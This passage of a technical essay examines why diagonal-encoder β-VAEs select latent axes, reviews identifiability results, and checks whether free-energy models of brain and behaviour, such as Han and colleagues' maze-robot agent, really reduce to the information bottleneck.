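Another finding is that as the penalties grew stronger, latents sampled from the encoder generally became less correlated, but the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated. This can happen when the mean of a nearly empty dimension is always a tenth of another dimension's mean, which makes the two means perfectly correlated. If the nearly empty dimension has noise of σ = 1 and the other dimension follows N(0, 1) with little noise, the samples have a correlation of only about 0.1 and a total correlation of 0.005 nats. Samples can therefore match a factorised prior closely while the means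 remain entangled.

### Why a diagonal encoder selects axes

All 12,600 models had diagonal encoders, so the comparison couldn't show what difference the diagonal form makes, but we can calculate it for Gaussian data. For the two components with variances of 4 and 1 from the previous section, with τ² = 0.5 and β = 1, the best encoder has one latent dimension for each component, with noise variances of 0.125 and 0.5. If we rotate the latent by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the model generates the same data distribution. But the optimal encoder noise is now correlated between the two dimensions, which a diagonal encoder can't represent. The best diagonal encoder has a noise variance of 0.2 in each dimension, and the free energy rises by 0.223 nats.

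The size of this penalty depends on how much the components' variances differ. For the same rotation, it is only 0.002 nats when the variances are 4 and 3.5, and zero when they are equal, so the axes are then arbitrary again.

Rolínek and colleagues extend the reasoning to nonlinear decoders by treating the decoder as linear near each code. Let cⱼ be the change in the image per unit of latent dimension j. The encoder's noise then adds a squared error of

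Σⱼ |cⱼ|² σⱼ²

When the noise is small, fixing the rate fixes the product of the σⱼ, so a set amount of precision must be divided among the dimensions. In their two-dimensional example, |c₁|² = 50 and |c₂|² = 3, and the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) σ₁σ₂, or about 24.5 σ₁σ₂. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is about 52.4 σ₁σ₂. The error is larger because the rotation makes the squared lengths more similar, so giving one dimension more precision helps less.

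They prove that the error is smallest when the vectors cⱼ are at right angles. In the example the vectors are not quite at right angles, and a small rotation would reduce 24.5 to 23.2. Locally, the encoder therefore does much the same as principal component analysis. The "by accident" in the paper's title refers to the fact that diagonal encoders are probably used because they are easy to compute.

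Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derive the connection for encoders of any shape. Let J be the matrix with columns cⱼ. For a Gaussian decoder and small β, the best covariance of the encoder's noise is approximately

( I + JᵀJ / (βτ²) )⁻¹

If the encoder's covariance matrix has to be diagonal, training pushes JᵀJ towards a diagonal matrix too, which means the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J become closer to orthogonal. A test of this on handwritten digits used encoders that allowed correlations only within blocks of two or three dimensions. In many cases JᵀJ showed the same blocks.

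Experiments that remove the diagonal restriction support this explanation. Rolínek and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the sprites. They scored them with a version of the mutual information gap, and also measured how far the decoder was from having orthogonal columns:

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.33 | 0.76 |
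| Ordinary variational autoencoder, diagonal encoder | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise or prior | 0.09 | 1.62 |

A decoder with random weights had a distance of 1.86. The β-VAE with full covariance has the same prior and the same kind of rate penalty as the β-VAE in the first row, but its score is close to that of an autoencoder with no rate penalty. Compression seems to help when the encoder is diagonal, since the β-VAE scored better than the ordinary model, although scores varied by about 0.1 to 0.15 between runs.

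Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, ran a similar test. They replaced the β-VAE's diagonal encoder with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can turn Gaussian noise into a much more flexible distribution. Averaged over ten runs, the mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on the sprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on simple three-dimensional scenes. If independence were the cause, these scores should have risen, because a flexible encoder should be able to match the prior better. The flow may also have changed how much information the latents carried, so the loss of the diagonal form may not explain the whole drop.

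### Why trained models still differ

If a diagonal encoder selects axes, we still need to explain why the random starting point has such a large effect. Kumar and Poole trained small models on 4,000 points generated from two latents with unequal effects on the data. With a diagonal encoder, the runs with the best variational bound all recovered the same axes, apart from order and sign, while runs that stopped at a worse bound often recovered rotated axes. They suggest that Locatello and colleagues' models may have differed because some hadn't reached the optimum. Other possible causes they mention are finite data and scores that are sensitive to harmless changes, such as stretching a single dimension. Near-ties like the 0.002-nat difference above would make the optimum hard to reach.

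Even at the optimum, the selected axes may not match the factors. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, a and b, determine two pixels with values 2a + b and b. The factors then change the image in directions that are not orthogonal. A linear variational autoencoder with a diagonal encoder recovers the principal components, so its latents are proportional to 0.85a + 0.53b and 0.53a − 0.85b, each a mixture of both factors. The diagonal encoder finds the factors only if they change the image in orthogonal directions and by different amounts.

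Factors with equal effects, such as horizontal and vertical position, can sometimes still separate. If positions are uniformly distributed, the encoder has to stretch the edges of the range to match a normal distribution. A unit step in the latent then moves the shape less near an edge than in the middle, so at most positions the two dimensions need different amounts of noise. A diagonal encoder can provide these amounts only if its dimensions follow the horizontal and vertical axes. This may be why two latent dimensions were enough for smooth, separate control of the blobs' position.

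### Why a larger β doesn't steadily help

The two-pixel example also shows why independent factors can be a problem for a diagonal encoder. Before we see the image, a and b are independent. Once we know the value of the first pixel, 2a + b, a larger a implies a smaller b, so a and b are correlated in the posterior. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) studies this conflict with normally distributed factors, a linear mixture and added noise, and measures how far the encoder is from the correct posterior over the factors.

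Sikka and colleagues prove that, for fully optimised models, the rate never increases as β rises, and the ordinary variational bound is highest at β = 1. If the decoder is fixed, the encoder is therefore closest to the decoder's posterior at β = 1. They conclude that β = 1 is then best for inferring the true factors, but this holds only if the fixed decoder is also correct.

If the decoder is trained too, changing β also changes the model that the encoder has to invert. Sikka and colleagues found that inference then didn't steadily improve or worsen as β increased. It was best at a finite value, both in their calculations for the linear model and in simulations with synthetic images of digits. Very high values must fail because once β passes a factor's variance threshold, the latent stops storing that factor, so the factor can't have its own dimension.

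### Results on identifiability from 2025 and 2026

A model is identifiable if every other model that fits the data equally well has the same latents, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes a shift towards defining disentanglement in these terms after Locatello and colleagues' work. Earlier definitions required only that the latents be independent, whereas with the later ones researchers look for the assumptions under which they can recover the true factors.

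*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) analyses models for black-and-white data in which the probability of each pixel depends on a weighted sum of the latents. As the number of pixels grows, all such models that fit the data equally well become nearly the same except for a rotation of the latent, even when the prior is learned. Having many pixels per input therefore doesn't determine the choice of axes in these models, and neither does a unit Gaussian prior, because rotation leaves it unchanged.

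Other results derive the latent axes from assumptions about the decoder. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves that certain structural constraints are enough to recover groups of latent dimensions, without requiring each factor to fit into a single dimension. It also explains theoretically why a sparsity penalty on the decoder's derivatives breaks the rotational symmetry of variational autoencoders, as earlier work found. Under this penalty, each latent should affect few pixels, and a rotated mixture of latents would generally affect more.

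Simon and colleagues assume that different factors change the data in orthogonal directions, as the diagonal encoder encourages. They prove that this assumption, together with a technical condition on how two such models may differ, identifies independent factors as long as at most one is Gaussian. Two Gaussian factors with equal effects could be rotated without violating the assumptions. A second theorem allows dependent factors if every combination of their values can occur.

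A test of the theorems used 720 normalizing flows and simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained only to fit the data fit it well but failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty that favoured orthogonal effects greatly improved recovery, about as much for dependent factors as for independent ones. When the factors were independent, the flows without the penalty also had a Gaussian prior with independent coordinates, so their failure is further evidence that such a prior isn't enough.

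This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues showed that recovering the factors requires assumptions about the data, and orthogonal effects are one such assumption. Real factors may not satisfy it, and in the two-pixel example they don't.

Compression may not be necessary for latents to match single factors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) trained plain autoencoders on synthetic images and then applied independent component analysis, which looks for directions in the latent space that are statistically independent and not Gaussian. On standard disentanglement scores, this beat the β-VAE and other specialised models in most comparisons and on average, with almost no tuning, though some of the competitors' results came from an earlier paper. The axes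 come from the shape of the distribution of latents. An encoder that matched N(0, I) perfectly would have erased that shape.

These successes come mainly from simulated data and synthetic images, where the factors are known and often independent by design. Simon and colleagues observe that variational autoencoders tend to fail on more complex data with dependent factors. They list as an open problem how to enforce orthogonal effects efficiently in high dimensions.

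## Does the reading hold for free-energy models of brain and behaviour?

The claim that free energy with a unit Gaussian prior is a special case of the information bottleneck also appears in brain modelling. Han and colleagues make it for a simulated agent whose habits and plans share one latent variable, and they link it to predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and passes on only what it failed to predict. They give the agent's full loss and its weights, so we can check the claim term by term.

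### The agent and its loss

The agent is a ball-shaped robot that has to leave a T-shaped maze by an exit at the top left or top right. It sees through a 360-degree camera with a resolution of 16 × 64 pixels. The robot gains 100 points for reaching an exit and loses 10 for hitting a wall.

At each step, a two-dimensional latent called the "intention" enters a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs. From this memory, one decoder reconstructs the current image, another predicts the next image, and a policy network chooses a movement. For habitual behaviour, the program draws the latent from N(0, I). For goal-directed behaviour, it uses a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the goal.

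Training replays recorded episodes, so the encoder can see what happened next. It computes the latent's mean and standard deviation from the memory, the current image and the next image. The loss for one step is

0.1 × error on the current image + error on the next image + 100 × KL( q(z|x) || N(0, I) ) + 30 × policy loss

plus a loss for separate networks that estimate future reward. The errors are negative log-probabilities. Han and colleagues chose the weights 0.1, 100 and 30 by grid search.

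To pursue a goal, the program freezes the networks and searches for suitable intentions. Given a picture of a place in the maze, it adjusts the means and variances of the next 16 latents until the predicted images resemble the picture, while the KL term keeps the latents close to the prior. It optimises 32 candidate sequences in parallel for 100 steps and keeps the best. The goal can also be to see as much or as little of a colour as possible, because the search requires only a score for the predicted images.

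Han and colleagues tested 32 agents on each goal, with six trials per agent. The agents had never trained on goals, but they succeeded in 97.9% of trials at reaching a pictured place, 97.4% and 100% at seeking a colour, and 99.5% and 100% at avoiding one. The colour goals required only the correct choice of exit, so an agent choosing at random would succeed about half the time.

### Checking the claim term by term

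The encoder receives the next image, which the latent must then help to predict, whereas a bottleneck between past and future would give the encoder only the past. If a lamp in the next image is red or green at random, this encoder can lower the loss by storing the colour, which an encoder given only the past couldn't do. The latent therefore stores what the past doesn't determine about the next image. In a fixed maze this is mainly the agent's own movement, which suits a variable called "intention". But both targets are among the encoder's inputs, so the model is closer to an autoencoder than to a predictor of the future.

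The memory changes which information is relevant. The decoders can use every latent so far, so a new latent helps only by adding to the earlier ones. For the next image, the relevant information is

I( Zₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁ )

The unit Gaussian prior does not depend on the past, so repeated information adds to the rate every time. If the latent encoded the choice of exit, which carries 0.693 nats, at ten successive steps, the rates would add up to at least 6.93 nats. Encoding the choice once and storing it in memory gives a lower total. This supports the link with predictive coding. In the agent that Han and colleagues examined, the memory separated left-going from right-going trials after several steps, but the latents at any single step did not. The choice apparently built up from small contributions.

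The weights matter more. With exact decoders, one nat of stored information can lower the error on any one image by at most one nat. A training sequence has 60 images, each with weight 1 as a next image and 0.1 as a current image. Even a fact that helped with every image could therefore lower the loss by at most 60 × 1.1 = 66 per nat, while storing it would add at least 100 per nat. If we ignore the policy loss, an ideal bottleneck with these weights would store nothing.

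The real decoders treat pixels as independent, so storing one fact can lower the error separately at every pixel it affects. Each image has 3,072 colour values. If the loss sums over them, storing the choice of exit adds 69.3 to the loss, and lowering the error on a single next image by 0.023 nats per value offsets this. As in the autoencoders discussed earlier, the decoder's assumptions create the trade-off.

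The policy loss also trains the encoder. The latent can therefore keep information that helps the agent move well, even if it doesn't help to predict images. We could treat the best movement, a*, as another target, and Han and colleagues derive an inequality that does this:

−ln( average of P(a*|z) over z from N(0, I) ) ≤ average of −ln P(a*|z) over z from q + KL( q || N(0, I) )

This is the variational bound again, with the best movement in place of the image. The left side measures how badly the agent acts from habit, and the right side uses latents from the encoder, which has hindsight. The KL term therefore has a second purpose, independent of compression, of making skills learned with hindsight carry over to habits. The inequality is only a motivation for the loss, because the policy is trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores movements by estimated reward, without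 access to the best one.

Han and colleagues also mistakenly say that the bottleneck maximises the information between the latent and "the model's prediction". It should be the information between the latent and the true target. If a decoder turned every latent into a different wrong picture, its predictions would still identify the latent perfectly. The loss compares predictions with real images, so the mistake doesn't affect the training.

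The free-energy part of the loss is therefore a variational bottleneck loss with two weighted targets, but the full loss is not. The reading doesn't require a unit Gaussian prior, since the bound holds for any prior.

### What the experiments varied

Han and colleagues removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered for habits. One version had a noiseless latent and no KL term. Another didn't predict images, and a third neither predicted the next image nor showed it to the encoder. They trained 32 agents of each kind and measured the efficiency and diversity of their habits. Efficiency was the inverse of the average number of steps to an exit, and diversity was the ratio of the less-used exit to the more-used one over 60 trials. They report that all three parts were crucial for habits that were both diverse and efficient.

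These comparisons can't isolate the effect of compression, because removing the noise also removed the penalty on information, and removing the next image changed both the encoder's input and the target.

An appendix comes closer, varying the KL weight from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps. A weight of 100 gave the best overall combination of diversity and efficiency, and very large weights gave very low diversity. Han and colleagues explain that a larger weight leaves less information in the latent and makes predictions less accurate, but they measured neither. We would expect low diversity if the latent were empty, because the policy would then have no random intention to follow. But a huge penalty could also reduce diversity by outweighing the other losses and disrupting learning.

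Estimating mutual information would help decide between these explanations. The latent has only two dimensions, so we could estimate it by comparing the encoder's density for each recorded step with its average over many steps. If compression shapes the habits, a higher weight should first remove the information that helps least with prediction and action, and the choice of exit should disappear later.

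### A prior that depends on context

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, changed the model substantially:

| | 2023 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 2 | 4 |
| Prior | N(0, I) | Gaussian computed from the images so far |
| Encoder's input | Memory, current and next image | Current image and a random later image |
| Decoder's input | Memory of all latents so far | Current latent only |
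| Weight on KL | 100 | 0.1 |
| Weight on policy loss | 30 | 100,000 |

Han and colleagues still refer to an information bottleneck, but without the condition that the prior is a unit Gaussian. They now use the term for the way the KL divergence limits the difference between habitual and goal-directed intentions.

We can work out what the new prior does to the bound. Let X be the pair of images that the encoder sees, and let C be the context, which is the network's memory of the images so far. Splitting the rate as before, but within each context, gives

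R = I(X;Z|C) + prior mismatch within each context

As with the context-dependent priors discussed earlier, the rate therefore bounds only the information that the latent adds to the context. The encoder sees the context only through the images, so

I(X;Z|C) = I(X;Z) − I(C;Z)

and anything the context already reveals is free. The images are also the target, and the decoder sees only the latent, so the full loss without the reward terms is

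D + βR = H(X) − (1 − β) I(X;Z) − β I(C;Z) + decoder mismatch + β × prior mismatch

With a fixed prior, the information terms cancel at β = 1, but here −I(C;Z) remains, so the loss favours latents that the context can predict. At β = 0.1, as in the 2024 model, both information terms favour storing more, and an ideal code would keep everything about both images. The exact bottleneck would therefore store nothing with the 2023 weights and everything with the 2024 weights. The trained latents keep an amount between these extremes that depends on the networks and the reward.

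With the new prior, the rate penalises departures from habit. Suppose that in some context an agent habitually goes left nine times in ten. A plan to go left has a rate of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, while a plan to go right has a rate of 2.303 nats. With an even prior, either plan would have a rate of 0.693 nats.

Han and colleagues use this in a model of how habits form. The agent acts on an average of its habitual and goal-directed latents, each weighted by one over its variance. A habit with σ = 0.5 therefore has four times the weight of a plan with σ = 1. During training, the variance of the habitual latent fell faster than that of the plan, so the habit gradually took over. In the 2023 model, the prior's variance was fixed at 1, so it couldn't show this change.

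To test the habits, they removed the reward at the left exit and gave the agent a picture of the right exit as its goal. Over the first two trials, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of earlier training switched to the right exit significantly more often than before. Agents with 160,000 or 320,000 steps changed much less. Psychologists find the same resistance in animals after long training. The result supports the model's account of competition between habits and plans, but a learned prior and a rule for combining the two latents could produce the same result without a shortage of information capacity.

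The 2024 weights also weaken the argument about skills carrying over. The training loss is an upper bound on the loss of habitual behaviour only if the KL term has at least as much weight as the policy loss. The 2023 weights of 100 and 30 meet this condition, but the 2024 weights fall short by a factor of a million. The policy loss isn't a log-probability, so the scales aren't strictly comparable. Still, the inequality alone doesn't explain why habits improved in the 2024 simulations.

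### Is model evidence the same as mutual information?

Han and colleagues' claim has a much broader precedent. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012), Karl Friston argues that information theory, theories of reward and free energy all describe the optimisation of one quantity, model evidence, which is the probability that a model gives to the data. He concludes that maximising evidence also maximises the mutual information between sensory samples and internal representations, "under complexity constraints".

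That condition does most of the work. The average log-evidence is

average of log p(x) = −H(X) − KL( data || model )

and neither term mentions a latent. A model with a powerful decoder can reach the maximum with an empty latent, which is the collapse described earlier. Evidence and mutual information rise together only if something forces the model to explain the data through its latent.

Friston also equates the time average of log-evidence with the negative entropy of the sensory data. This holds only if the model's distribution exactly matches that of the data. If a coin is fair but the model expects heads nine times in ten, the average surprise (negative log-evidence) is 1.204 nats, while the entropy is 0.693 nats. The average over time must also equal the average over the distribution of data, a property called ergodicity.

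The reading is also harder to apply to agents that act. The derivation of the bottleneck loss treats H(Y) as constant because the data are given, but an agent that chooses where to look can lower H(Y) by seeking out monotonous views. Its free energy would then fall without any improvement in its code. Han and colleagues' agents have little opportunity to do this because their policy learns from reward.

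Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, give a more explicit connection. They assume that the uncertainty left after an observation is small, so that a single point can stand for the whole distribution over latents. With ergodicity, the time average of free energy then becomes

H(X|Z) + H(Z)

which looks like a trade-off between prediction and compression. But for discrete variables, this sum is the joint entropy of X and Z, and if the code is a deterministic function of the input, it always equals H(X). Take the earlier example in which X is a whole number from 1 to 8. Copying X gives 0 + 2.079 nats, recording only whether it is odd or even gives 1.386 + 0.693, and a constant code gives 2.079 + 0. This is the tie at β = 1 again.

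For continuous latents, a fixed prior breaks the tie in a way that has little to do with information. The prior N(0, 1) gives a point at μ a penalty of ½μ² plus a constant. Dividing every μ by ten cuts the variable part of the penalty to a hundredth, but the decoder can undo the scaling, so the code loses no information. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, noise limits this scaling, because a smaller signal is harder to tell from the noise. The point approximation removes that limit. Sengupta and colleagues interpret the penalty as metabolic, with common states such as a neuron's resting voltage using little energy and rare excursions using a lot. That may be a good model of energy use, but the penalty doesn't limit how much information a neuron's state can encode.

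Takuya Isomura's *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* (2018) treats maximising mutual information and minimising average free energy as different aims, and proposes a quantity that combines them. In a simple linear network with constant output noise, mutual information keeps rising as the variance of the outputs grows. If the output is ax plus noise of variance 1, and x is standard normal, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + a²), while the rate with a unit Gaussian prior is ½a², which grows much faster. A network that maximises information would therefore amplify its signal without limit, while a free-energy network would stop when further amplification no longer reduced the prediction error enough to offset the higher rate.

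The 2026 study *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* examines Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. It states that free energy is formally related to the information bottleneck if the data distribution is stationary, the latent posteriors are approximately Gaussian, and the distribution the brain infers serves as the encoder. It then uses the variational bottleneck to measure the trade-offs that it attributes to the free-energy principle.

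Stationary data give the mutual information a fixed meaning, the code can't be defined without an encoder, and Gaussian posteriors only make the calculation easier. But none of these assumptions determines what the code should keep information about. The study's bottleneck keeps information about behaviourally significant goals, whereas free energy normally concerns the sensory input. A code can be excellent for a goal and still reconstruct the input badly, so a good bottleneck score isn't evidence of low free energy. The score is still a reasonable measure of how well a network serves its task, and the study doesn't need the formal relation to free energy to use it that way.

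### The free energy of perception and the free energy of plans

Active inference uses two quantities with similar names. Variational free energy, the D + R of the earlier sections, scores beliefs about observations that the agent has already made. Expected free energy scores actions by the observations they are likely to bring. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, relate expected free energy to six theories of decision-making and information, including rate–distortion theory and reinforcement learning. For an action a, they write it as

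G(a) = −( average of ln p*(o) ) − I(S;O|a)

where o is a future observation, p* gives high probability to observations that the agent prefers, and S is the hidden state of the world.

The mutual information here has a minus sign, so minimising G makes an agent seek information. Suppose an agent has no preference between two possible observations, which makes the first term 0.693 nats. If one action brings an observation that reveals which of two equally likely exits is open, its G is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If another action brings an observation unrelated to the exits, its G is 0.693, so the agent favours the first action. The bottleneck loss instead penalises information between input and latent. The two are consistent because I(S;O|a) measures how much an observation will reveal about the world, while I(X;Z) measures how much of an input the agent stores.

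Sweeney and colleagues leave variational inference as a model of perception outside their review. Their correspondences therefore can't show that a latent trained on images is a bottleneck code. Their rule for choosing among actions does contain something like a rate, however. The agent picks a distribution π over actions that minimises

average of G(a) under π + (1/γ) KL( π || π₀ )

where π₀ describes its habits and γ controls how strongly the agent favours actions with a low G. In the example, with γ = 1 and no habits, it chooses the informative action two times in three.

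By the same algebra as before, the KL term averaged over many situations is the sum of the information that the action carries about the situation and the mismatch between average behaviour and habit. So 1/γ corresponds to β, and G corresponds to the distortion. This is a rate–distortion problem, not a bottleneck in the sense of Tishby and colleagues, because someone has to specify the preferences in G.

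The vocabulary makes these quantities easy to confuse. In its passage on the bottleneck, the 2023 paper by Han and colleagues uses "expected free energy" for the training loss, which is variational free energy averaged over data. Their planning step also minimises variational free energy, with the goal picture in place of a future observation, and includes no reward for gaining information. It handles one goal at a time, so its KL term is the penalty for a single plan, whereas mutual information is an average over many inputs.

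### Critics of the free-energy formulation

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, draw a different distinction, between two ways to justify using a free energy to choose actions. One trades accuracy against uncertainty, and gives a rule for acting when a model is uncertain or the capacity to process information is limited. The other measures how far beliefs and policies deviate from given reference models, and treats the choice of action as inference. Gottwald and Braun place active inference in the second group.

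The distinction determines whether the weight on the KL term can be chosen freely. It can if the term penalises the use of limited capacity, but in Bayesian inference, as noted earlier, the weight has to be 1. Han and colleagues motivate their loss by inference but choose the weights by grid search. We therefore can't tell from good performance at a weight of 100 or 0.1 whether a limit on capacity or a better match between habits and plans was responsible.

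Chenguang Lu makes a more specific criticism. Lu (2025), in *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle*, argues that Friston's principle has a theoretical flaw and should give way to a principle based on information efficiency. Lu's later paper, *A Key Flaw in the Minimum Free Energy Principle* (2026), traces the flaw to the symbol q(z). In variational Bayes, q(z) is shorthand for q(z|x), the belief after observing x. Lu argues that Friston and his co-authors usually treat q(z) as a separate distribution that doesn't depend on x. Averaged over data, the two interpretations give different losses, which in the notation used here are

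F₂ = D + R

F₁ = D + prior mismatch

The rate is the mutual information plus the prior mismatch, so F₂ exceeds F₁ by I(X;Z). An agent that minimises F₁ therefore incurs no penalty for storing information. F₁ is also the InfoVAE loss of Zhao and colleagues with both weights, α and λ, set to 1.

Lu illustrates the difference with numbers from 1 to 100 drawn from two overlapping Gaussians, where the latent says which Gaussian a number came from. Adding Lu's values for F₁ and the information gives F₂:

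| Quantity minimised | Information stored (bits) | F₁ (bits) | F₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₂ | 0.621 | 5.76 | 6.38 |
| F₁ | 0.954 | 5.58 | 6.53 |

Without a penalty on information, the best code assigns every number to one Gaussian with certainty, even where the two overlap. Lu also gives a case in which F₁ rises while training lowers F₂. A third calculation, in which an agent steers the number to 75, is less convincing. Lu lists 6.38 bits of information for it, but this is the entropy before the agent acts minus the entropy afterwards, so it isn't a mutual information within one joint distribution.

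The algebra is correct, but it is doubtful that it applies to most free-energy models. The complexity term in the review by Da Costa and colleagues is the penalty in F₂. Han and colleagues also write the dependence on the images explicitly. When a model adjusts q(z) separately for each observation, the resulting distribution depends on x even if the notation leaves x out.

Lu reports that Friston confirmed by email that the averaged free energy is F₁, and agreed that the entropy of the data minus F₁ can be read as a kind of meaningful information, but we have only Lu's account of these replies. Part of the disagreement may come from planning, where an agent's beliefs about future states can't depend on observations that haven't arrived yet. Expected free energy can also be written as a divergence plus a conditional entropy, much like F₁.

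The remedy that Lu proposes is close to the bottleneck. It minimises R − sG, where R now stands for the mutual information itself and G is the entropy of the data minus the distortion. Dividing by s gives D + (1/s) I(X;Z) minus a constant, which is the β-VAE loss with β = 1/s and no prior mismatch. Lu's measure of efficiency is G/R. In the notation used here, this equals

1 − decoder mismatch / I(X;Z)

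so the efficiency is 1 whenever the decoder is exact. A code that stores 0.1 nats and a code that stores 10 nats can both be perfectly efficient, and maximising efficiency doesn't determine how much the brain should store.
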